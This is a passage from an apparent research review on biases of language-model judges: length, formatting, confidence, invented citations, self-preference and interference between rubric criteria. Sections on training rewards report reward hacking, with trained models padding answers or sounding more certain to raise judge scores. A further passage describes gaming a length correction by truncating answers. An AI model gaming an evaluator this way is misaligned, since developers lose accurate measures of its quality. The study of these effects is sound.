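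For example, suppose half of a model's answers are 200 words longer than the baseline's and the other half are the same length. The standard deviation of the differences is 100 words, so tanh(Δ/σ) is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 for the longer answers and zero for the rest. If the fit gives θ = −0.6 and φ = 1.25, and the requests are equally difficult (so the last term drops out), the result is:

| Answers | Sum of terms | Win rate | Sum without length | Corrected win rate |
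|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words longer | −0.6 + 1.25 × 0.96 = 0.6 | 65% | −0.6 | 35% |
| Same length | −0.6 | 35% | −0.6 | 35% |
| All | | 50% | | 35% |

The raw win rate makes the model look as good as the baseline. The corrected rate is its win rate when the two models' responses were equal in length.

On the real leaderboard, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% with the concise prompt to 64.3% with the detailed one. The correction narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covers only 38 models, and the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

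Developers can exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, because the regression then attributes their losses to length and removes them from the score. One set of GPT-4 answers shortened this way had a win rate of 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after it. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

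### When the correction removes deserved credit

In the worked example, the correction treats the whole difference between 65% and 35% as an effect of length. But the model may have written more on the subjects it knew best, so some of the extra wins may have been deserved. The regression can't separate the effect of length from that of quality because it includes no measure of correctness or completeness.

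Hu and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-4's answers under three prompts, including a "quality enhancement" prompt that asked for relevant, logical and detailed answers. They also collected human votes on pairs of answers matched for length. To match the lengths, they prepared five sets of reference answers, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each answer with a reference from the same range.

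| Prompt | People, original pairs | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, length-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled rate with people's votes on the original pairs and find it 17 points too low for the quality-enhancement prompt. That gap overstates the error, because those votes include people's own preference for length, which the correction is meant to remove. Against the length-matched votes, which are a fairer standard, the length-controlled rate is about 10 points too low for the quality-enhancement prompt, 2 too low for the detailed prompt and 6 too high for the concise one. This comparison is still inexact, because the matched pairs change the length of the reference answer, while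 the regression estimates the effect of changing the length of the model's answer.

The correction also depends on variation in length. If every answer in the worked example had been 200 words longer than the baseline's, there would have been no pairs of equal length to show how the model performs without the extra length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. The correction does not remove every benefit of choosing the right length, either. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one small model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the length instructions changed.

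### When a preference for length changes a ranking

Suppose a judge adds a bonus of b points for every word. The difference in average score between models A and B is then

(q_A − q_B) + b(L_A − L_B)

where q is a model's true quality and L its average length. The bias reverses the order only if the worse model writes more and the length bonus is larger than the gap in quality. If both models write equally long answers on average, the bias can change many individual verdicts without changing the ranking.

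Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, tested judges that listen to spoken answers. They took pairs that people had called a tie and in which one transcript was at least five tokens (words or parts of words) longer. Every judge chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. Even so, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. They think the correlation is high because the bias mainly affects close pairs, ties make up only about 20% of their data, and the bias does not favour particular models.

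The explanation is plausible, but they did not recompute the ranking without the bias, and a correlation of 0.90 still allows large errors. Uncorrected AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.94 with human votes, yet the length correction moved one version of GPT-4 up 20 places. Before correction, Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, scored about 6 points below a fine-tuned Mistral model whose answers averaged 2,616. After correction, it scored about 10 points higher than the Mistral model. A high overall correlation therefore doesn't make the scores reliable for choosing between two models of similar quality when one writes much more than the other.

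### What happens when the verdicts become training rewards

A bias that affects only close comparisons can still have a large effect in reinforcement learning, where the judge usually scores several answers by the same model to the same prompt. These answers tend to be close in quality, so a small bonus for length can decide which ones get the highest reward. Training on those rewards makes the model's next answers a little longer, and the process repeats.

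In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with a judge's rubric scores as the reward. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. This happened even with the stronger of the two training judges.

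The design of the rubrics may have contributed more to longer answers than the judge's own preference for length. Every criterion carried positive points, so the model could gain points by adding statements and lost none for irrelevant ones. Even a perfectly accurate judge would have rewarded longer answers. The judge's leniency made this worse. Compared with three stronger judges, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones, and a longer answer gives a lenient judge more text to mistake for a match.

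*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar growth in answer length on legal and financial questions, from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900. Answers grew with every training judge, which suggests that the cause is more likely something the runs shared, such as the rubrics, than one judge's bias. But in *Health-SCORE* (2026), training with rubric rewards shortened a medical model's answers from 683 tokens to 364. None of these studies compares a length-biased judge with an unbiased one on the same rubric, so the judge's share of the growth is unknown.

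Hu and colleagues estimated how much length inflates the apparent benefit of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The method lengthened the answers of three TÜLU 2 models by about 40% to 50% and raised their win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Against references of matching length, the gains were a sixth to a third smaller.

A developer can also subtract points for length during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model this way, with a reward model as the judge. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Neither change occurred in training without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that once extra words no longer raised its reward, the model learned to raise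 it by sounding more certain.

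## Preference for formatting, confident wording and the judge's own style

Subtracting points for length doesn't remove a judge's other preferences, which may be why the model that Lamparth and colleagues trained could still gain reward by sounding certain. Judges also respond to headings and bullet points, to citations, and to text that resembles their own. To show that such a response is a bias, researchers have to change the feature without changing the content, which is much easier for some features than for others.

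### Formatting

Formatting is the easiest feature to isolate because the same content can appear with or without it. Soumik reused the five judges from the padding test and showed them pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that chat models use for headings, bold type and bullet points. The score works like the padding score, and positive values mean a preference for markdown. The markdown answer originally came first in every pair, so Soumik added pairs in the opposite order and averaged the results.

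Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B +0.40. Only GPT-4o was close to neutral, at +0.10. Formatting affected four of the five judges more than padding did, in some cases much more.

Headings and lists can make a text easier to read, so a preference for markdown could be reasonable, but four of the judges chose it more often than people did. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. With so few pairs, the human figure could be off by almost 18 points either way, which is enough to explain the gap for the judge at 73% but not for the one at 97%.

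People may share the judges' preference for structure more than this small check suggests. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people, using answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions, with each answer rewritten to add one feature. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vague wording. Language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

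Formatting seems to affect verdicts much less when one answer is wrong than when both are equally good, at least in mathematics, where a judge can check the working. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges 500 school mathematics problems, each with a correct solution in plain text and an incorrect one with typeset equations, step headers and labels. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, GPT-OSS-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%. Even if formatting caused every error, it changed fewer than one in ten of any judge's verdicts.

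### Fluent answers that contain errors

Mistakes may be easier to hide in ordinary prose. Wu and Aji planted flaws in machine-written answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them (*Style Over Substance*, 2025, first circulated in 2023). Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

The human raters contributed to the problem. When Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings on several dimensions, the language models' assessments improved, especially on factual accuracy, but the crowd workers' did not improve significantly. Perhaps the models had detected some of the errors but given them too little weight in a single verdict, while the crowd workers had missed them. A judge trained on the choices of workers who had not checked the facts could then learn to favor fluent answers.

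The result also depends on how serious each planted flaw was. A wrong date in a full explanation may do less harm than omitting half the explanation, so a rater who prefers the answer with the wrong date isn't necessarily biased.

Newer models can notice faulty reasoning in otherwise good answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language-model judges and eight "typed decision models", most of which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In one test, they inserted a logical error into the clearer of two answers with the same correct result. The median typed decision model lowered its probability for that answer by 0.83, almost a complete reversal. The questions were in mathematics and science, so the finding may not apply to essays or advice.

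### Hedged and confident wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers without changing whether they were correct. In one test, the judge only had to mark each answer right or wrong against a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 91.2% with a confident phrase and 73.7% with a hedge. People graded hedged and plain answers with almost equal accuracy (87.0% and 87.3%).

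In a second test, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, shown in both orders:

| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama 3 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | hedged | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| plain | plain | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| confident | plain | 90.9% | 83.3% |
| hedged | confident | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| hedged | plain | 88.3% | 72.0% |

Both judges were less accurate when the correct answer contained a confident phrase and the incorrect one was plain. They penalised hedges heavily and confident phrases slightly, so plain statements did best. In the first test, however, GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more likely to accept GPT-4's correct answers when they contained a hedge.

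The penalty for hedging can reverse which of two models wins. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. Training on such verdicts would teach a model to leave out expressions of uncertainty.

More recent judges seem less sensitive to hedging when they can tell which answer is right. Yin and colleagues made false answers assertive ("It is definitively established that") and true ones hesitant ("It is possible that"). Their three judges still chose the true answer 92% to 99% of the time. The judge's instructions also affect how much assertive wording sways it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline prompt. The shift was at most 2 points under another prompt and 8 to 14 points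 under a third, which appears to have rewarded qualities such as fluency and authority.

A hedge can also be part of the content. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven models score hedged and confident versions of job-interview answers. All seven scored the confident versions higher, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. One hedged answer describes Big-O notation, which expresses how an algorithm's running time or memory use grows, as "mainly" about the worst case, and the confident version drops that word. The hedged version is more accurate, because programmers also use the notation for average cases. A judge that marks it down is penalising accuracy as well as tone. In other answers a hedge may be a fault, for example if the writer has no reason for doubt.

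### Invented citations

*OffsetBias* (2024) introduced the term "concreteness bias" for giving extra credit to specific details such as numbers, technical terms and cited authorities. It treats this bias as separate from length bias, although such details usually make an answer longer.

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, invented sources had a much larger effect than assertive wording. The researchers added fabricated citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon to false answers and left the true ones plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer 78.8% of the time and GPT-OSS-120b 71.2%. Gemma 4 26B chose it 51.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

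Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on the original pairs, so some of these errors might have happened without the invented sources. Their confidence test gives an indirect baseline because it draws on the same collection of questions. The judges were right at least 92% of the time in that test, despite wording meant to mislead them. Unless the assertive wording helped the judges by counting against the wrong answers, the questions were not very hard, and the invented sources account for most of the drop in accuracy.

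Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite reaction, with typed decision models avoiding answers that contained citations. They added a fake citation (an invented book, web address or quotation) to one of two answers, and counted only verdict changes beyond those that came from repeating the same prompt. Without a citation, the median typed decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time. This rose to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The five language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reacted similarly to a citation on the better answer.

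The kind of citation may explain the conflict. Lukassen and colleagues appended theirs in brackets, and some were absurd, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation supporting an answer about a bird leaving its nest. In the other study, the sources were part of the argument and usually looked plausible. It is reasonable for a judge to mark down an answer that cites an obviously fabricated source. Neither experiment tested real sources. The studies also used different judge models, and newer ones may mark down suspect citations more often.

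In Yin and colleagues' test, every citation is on the false answer, so a judge that rejects any answer with a citation gets a perfect score. A test can distinguish careful checking from blanket distrust of citations only if it puts citations on both true and false answers.

The 2026 judges also penalised padding and were sensitive to emotional tone. For the typical typed decision model, rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut accuracy from 99% to 42%. But that answer was better only in clarity and coherence, and an emotional rewrite can damage both. Lukassen and colleagues accept that the rewritten answers may have deserved to lose some credit.

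### Do judges favour answers from their own family?

If judges reward a certain style, they may also reward models that write as they do. Mikhailov and colleagues tested this with twelve pairings of a judge and a "generator", the model that wrote the answer. In two pairings the judge graded its own answers, and in the other ten it graded those of a model from the same family. Their score can be written as

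self-preference = (J − H) − (C − H)

Here J is how often the judge picks the generator's answer, H is how often people pick it, and C is how often six control judges from other families pick it, on average.

Nine of the twelve pairings scored between +5.2 and +11.0 percentage points, and the largest score was for GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. The other three were negative. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own answers (−3.2), and Llama 3.1 70B had no clear preference for or against Llama 3.3 70B's (−1.3, with a margin of error that includes zero). On average, self-preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness and weakest for safety.

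The score doesn't control for human preference if all the judges grade the same pairs, because H cancels out and leaves only J − C. Suppose people pick a generator's answers 60% of the time, the judge 58% and the control judges 50%. The score is then +8, although the judge picks the generator's answers slightly less often than people do. A positive score means that a judge picks a related model's answers more often than the control judges do, but it doesn't show that the judge overrates them.

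Length could explain some of the pattern too. GPT-4 wrote the shortest English answers of the five generators, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers in each of the other six languages. Of the twelve judges, GPT-4o-mini had the strongest preference for length, whereas GPT-5 chose longer English answers less often than people did. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers and marked down GPT-4's, while GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's, as one would expect from length alone.

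The Claude results do not fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 chose longer answers more often than people did, but it still favoured the mostly short answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points. By contrast, Zarei and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120b judge summaries of nearly equal length, including its own, and found no overall self-preference compared with the other judges. This result covers only one model, and the summaries were close to paraphrases of one another.

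### Separating self-preference from better answers

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which can be tested on questions with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of this preference was justified. Harmful preference, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions that the judge had answered badly.

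Even those cases are ambiguous, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may accept any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how judges voted on their own answers with how they voted on another model's. With this control, only 51% of the examples of self-preference from earlier work remained statistically significant. But those examples accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference, so the control removed many weak cases but little of the overall effect.

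Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the scores of three other language models as the standard of quality and measures how far a judge overrates its own answers against that standard. Any taste that all four models share will therefore count as quality.

### Familiar text

The leading explanation for self-preference is that judges reward text they find predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

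perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier text))

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the judge assigns to each token wᵢ given everything before it. Perplexity is low when the judge assigns high probability to the text, as a model usually does with its own answers.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared model judges with people on pairs of answers that differed in perplexity. The judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, whether or not a judge had written it. On this account, a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, and it will also favour answers from any other model that writes similarly.

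Later work suggests that predictability explains only part of self-preference. To control for predictability, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. If predictability were the whole cause, the ratio there should have been 1, meaning no self-preference. It was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but only 1.03 on HealthBench. The control is rough, because a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable within that quarter.

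Perplexity also leaves much of judges' preference for certain languages unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges that compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. One judge still favoured English over Chinese when the two answers were equally predictable.

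Recognition might explain some of the remaining self-preference. The rubric study also asked judges whether they had written each answer. Self-preference was much stronger for answers that a judge correctly recognised as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on LiveCodeBench. But the most typical answers are probably also the easiest to recognise, so this doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. Telling a judge who wrote an answer seems to matter little. Lukassen and colleagues attributed the worse answer to a famous model and the better one to an old, weak model, and these labels didn't clearly bias any of the language-model judges from 2026 that they tested.

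### One preference for polish or several?

A preference for familiar text could explain most of these effects. Chat models tend to write fluent, well-formatted text with few hedges, so a judge that favours text like its own would favour all of those features. Alternatively, judges may have learned several separate preferences that happen to reward the same kind of answer.

If there were a single preference, judges that strongly favour one feature should also favour the others. Soumik's scores show no clear sign of this:

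| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The correlation between the columns is about 0.27, which means very little with five judges. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured markdown but not length, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral on both but often rejected correct answers because they were hedged. When Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis, the markdown score fell from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No strategy in the study consistently reduced the preference for length across all the judges. Xu and colleagues likewise found that different superficial cues shifted a judge's internal activations in different directions.

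These preferences may be distinct but still affect verdicts mostly when a judge cannot tell which answer is better. Among the typed decision models, most cues mainly changed uncertain verdicts, reversing 30% of those given with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions and could also overturn confident verdicts.

Testing many judges on many features would help to show whether a single bias explains the results, but researchers would also need to measure each judge's accuracy without the misleading cues. Otherwise, a weak judge would do badly on every test, which would look like a single bias. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 came first in all three of Yin and colleagues' tests, which covered citations, confidence and formatting, but this may only mean that it is the most capable of the three judges.

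Fein and colleagues removed much of a reward model's preference for length by subtracting one direction from its activations. Doing the same to a judge would test more directly whether its preferences for length, markdown and plain, unhedged wording are separate or come from a single preference for polish. If they come from a single preference, subtracting the length direction should also weaken the other two.

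## How criteria judged in one call affect one another

A judge's verdict on one criterion can change because of the other criteria in the same call, even though the answer stays the same. The judge writes its verdicts in sequence, so each can influence the next. If R is the full rubric, x is the answer and v₁ to vₙ are the verdicts, the probability of a set of verdicts in a joint call is

P(v₁, …, vₙ | x, R) = P(v₁ | x, R) · P(v₂ | x, R, v₁) · … · P(vₙ | x, R, v₁, …, vₙ₋₁)

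When a judge scores all the criteria in one call, each verdict depends on the whole rubric, every earlier verdict, and any explanations the judge has already written. In a separate call, the verdict on a criterion r depends only on x and r.

The scores from a joint call are not independent measurements. Suppose a judge grades the answer about the sky for completeness and then for clarity. After writing that the answer leaves out the red sunset, it may rate the text as less clear than it otherwise would have. The list of criteria can also affect the scores before the judge writes anything. If the prompt includes a criterion about sunsets, the judge may grade the explanation of blue light more strictly. Some of this influence could be useful, for instance if checking one criterion reveals a mistake that bears on another.

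### Earlier scores in the context

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) looked for this dependence in GPT-4's scores for news summaries. They asked GPT-4 for four scores in one call, always in the same order: coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Coherence and consistency are different qualities, because a well-organised summary can still misreport the facts. The correlation between scores for the two was 0.315 for human experts and 0.979 for GPT-4, so GPT-4's consistency score added almost no information to its coherence score.

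Part of that gap arises because the experts rated most summaries near the top of the scale for consistency, and scores that vary so little rarely correlate strongly with anything. The experiment also had no separate calls for comparison, so GPT-4 might have confused the two qualities even if it had judged each in its own call.

Stureborg and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 score coherence first, second, third or fourth. The rank correlation with the experts' coherence scores was 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 respectively. Interference from earlier scores would produce a decline like this, but the drop is small and the paper gives no margin of error.

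In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that presented the text as a revision and gave a made-up "prior score", a random number below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The researchers tested a warning to disregard the note in only one case, and it did not reduce the shift.

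Kapetanovic and colleagues found that adding the note greatly changed the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to each possible score, but changing the planted score in the note had little effect. The judge may have treated the note as a sign that the text had already failed once. The experiment shows that a score in the context can shift the next one, but the planted score was for the text's overall quality, so the result doesn't show how much verdicts on different criteria shift one another.

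### Changing the list around a criterion

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests that directly. An ideal judge would satisfy

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r] for any two lists R and R′ that contain r

Here M is the judge, c is the conversation it grades, and [r] selects its verdict on criterion r. The verdict on a criterion should be the same whatever other criteria are on the list.

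The researchers check this by changing the list in four ways. They compare a criterion on its own with the same criterion in the full list, a short list with a longer one that contains it, and the same list in different orders. They also add criteria from unrelated conversations, which a good judge would ignore. For Qwen3-32B, the largest of their four open-weight judges, these shares of verdicts stayed the same:

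| Change to the list | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one criterion to the full list | 88.7% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Different order | 90.0% | 74.0% | 70.3% |
| Irrelevant criteria added | 89.2% | 72.6% | 69.4% |

HealthBench uses yes-or-no verdicts on up to ten criteria per conversation. ResearchQA has scientific questions with an average of 7.5 criteria, and FLASK has general requests with three. Both use five-point scales, on which a verdict can change more easily, and this probably explains much of their lower agreement between joint and separate calls. But when the two calls gave different scores on these datasets, the difference averaged about 1.5 points.

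The most striking figure in the study is that Qwen3-32B's joint call matched its separate calls on every criterion in only 36% of HealthBench conversations. This sounds much worse than 88.7%, but it is nearly the same result. If each verdict has an 88.7% chance of matching and the changes are independent, the chance that ten verdicts all match is

0.887¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

The same calculation works for shorter lists, which the researchers drew at random from the full ones:

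| Criteria in the call | Verdicts that match | Full matches expected if changes are independent | Full matches observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 61% | 60% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 37% | 35% |

The low rate of full matches on HealthBench, 36%, therefore reflects many scattered changes, about one verdict in nine, rather than a group of conversations where the joint call went badly wrong. The test set had 50 conversations, a tenth of the 500, so the margin of error on that rate is about 13 points either way. The changes cluster more on ResearchQA. With eight criteria, 22% of questions had a full match, about twice the share expected if the changes were independent.

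Total scores are more stable than the rate of full matches suggests. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's totals from joint and separate calls differed by 2.3 points on average, within a range of about 30, and correlated at 0.91. One reason is that changes on different criteria can cancel out. In an example from FLASK, a model had filled in a blank with "business ethics management" and cited no source. In separate calls, Qwen3-14B gave the answer 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability. In the joint call, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, but a developer would have drawn different conclusions about what was wrong with the answer.

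### Ruling out chance

A verdict can change between identical calls, so a test of interference has to account for how often that happens. Each of the four open-weight judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a call. That rules out randomness as the main cause, but not a general sensitivity to wording, in which almost any edit to the prompt would change some verdicts. Such a sensitivity would explain why reordering the list and adding irrelevant criteria changed about as many verdicts as moving from one criterion to the full list. A useful control would be to reword the instructions without changing the criteria.

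Commercial judges are less repeatable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three recent lower-priced models give about 5,000 verdicts on material such as learners' essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Each model graded everything once in separate calls and once in joint calls, then repeated the joint calls for a tenth of the items.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between joint and separate calls | Verdicts that differ between identical joint calls | Excess (points) |
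|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 |

The excess is calculated only from the items that the judges graded twice in joint calls, so it differs slightly from the first column minus the second. For all three judges, the excess is too large to be due to chance. More than half of the raw difference between joint and separate calls would have occurred anyway, so a comparison without repeated calls would have made the interference look at least twice as large as it was. The joint calls came eight days after the separate ones, so the excess would also include the effect of any change to the hosted models in between.

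### What the judge attends to

The interference researchers also measured attention inside Qwen3-14B as it graded ResearchQA answers in joint calls. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text when it writes each token. As the judge wrote its analysis of a criterion, 62% of the attention they counted went to that same analysis, and an average of about 4% went to the analysis of each other criterion. The share was much higher for some pairs, such as the first two criteria, where 17% of the attention during the second analysis went to the first.

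After training that brought the model's joint verdicts closer to its separate ones, the 17% fell to 5% and the average for other analyses fell to 1.4%. Interference and attention to other criteria fell together, as we would expect if earlier analyses influence later verdicts. But the measurements come from ten answers and one model. High attention to a passage also doesn't prove that the passage changed the verdict, since the judge might attend to an earlier analysis only to keep the format consistent. A stronger test would be to edit or remove the earlier analysis and check whether the later verdict changes.

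### Halo

In the FLASK example, the joint call pushed two scores apart. The halo effect is the opposite pattern, in which a general impression pulls scores on different criteria together. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after he found that officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were more correlated than those qualities could plausibly be. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 human biases, including the halo effect, and found each bias in at least some of the models. The tests involved management decisions rather than grading.

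Correlated scores are not enough to show halo. People who write grammatically often argue well too, so even a perfect grader would give them similar marks for both. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore uses residual correlation. A statistical model first predicts each score from the overall quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is what the prediction misses:

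residual = actual score − predicted score

The halo score is the average correlation between a judge's residuals (its scores minus the model's predictions) on different criteria. Suppose the model predicts 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument on two essays. A judge gives the first essay 160 for both and the second 80 for both. If its scores for the two criteria usually miss in the same direction, the residuals are positively correlated and the judge shows halo. If the grammar residual doesn't help predict the argument residual, the correlation is zero.

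Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese essays by students preparing for Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Each judge gave all five scores in one call. Halo scores averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The judges had to reply in at most 100 tokens, which left no room for an explanation before the scores. Judges that write an analysis first may behave differently.

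At first the judges seemed to show somewhat more halo than trained human raters. But the human scores came from English essays with a different rubric. When Sunkavalli had the judges score those same English essays and analysed all the scores together, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
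| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that the judges show more halo than trained raters, and leaves the question open. That caution seems right, because the measure is unstable. The same human raters had halo scores between 0.00 and 0.26 when the analysis included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it included the judges. With only two raters, the statistical model may include their shared impression of an essay in its estimate of the essay's actual quality, which would lower their halo scores.

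Comparing joint and separate calls avoids much of this difficulty because the judges, essays and rubric stay the same. Sunkavalli rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays with six cheaper judges, using one criterion per call. The judges' median halo score fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The joint call therefore accounts for roughly half of the halo in this test. The other half cannot come from earlier scores or neighbouring criteria, since the separate calls contained neither. It may be a real relationship between the qualities that the statistical model failed to remove, or a general impression of the essay may affect the judge's verdict on any criterion.

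Halo should distort judgments most when an answer is good in one respect and bad in another. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that can read images as well as text, includes pairs of answers in which each is better on a different criterion. Judging all the criteria in one call generally made judges less sensitive to these trade-offs, although the effect varied between models. The prompt told judges to analyse each criterion "independently and exclusively", but that instruction alone did not prevent the problem.

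### Criteria and the overall verdict

Many rubrics also ask for an overall verdict, which is another way for a general impression to affect the scores. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges gave their preference between answers overall and on each of five criteria: completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models graded, style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores. Conciseness scores correlated only weakly, and safety scores were nearly the same for most models.

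The paper interprets this as a hidden weighting that favors style and completeness over the other criteria. But a halo effect would also produce the correlation with style if the judges first decided which answer was better and then credited it with better style, and the correlation cannot show which came first. One could test this by improving only an answer's style and checking whether its overall score rises, then improving only its correctness and checking whether its style score rises.

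*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more formal measure, schematic adherence, which asks how well a judge's criterion scores predict its overall verdict. As *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) explains it, the calculation fits a regression

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + βₖfₖ + ε

where o is the overall verdict, f₁ to fₖ are the scores on the k criteria, each β is a weight and ε is the part that the scores do not explain. A second version adds squares and products of the scores. The measure is the larger of the two R² values, where R² is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the regression explains. It ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

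A schematic adherence (R²) of 0.10 means that the overall verdict depends mostly on something outside the rubric, or that much of it is noise. But a high value does not show that the judge assessed the criteria separately. If a judge formed one impression and copied it into every score, an error called complete halo, R² would be 1, the highest possible value, because the criterion scores would predict the overall verdict perfectly.

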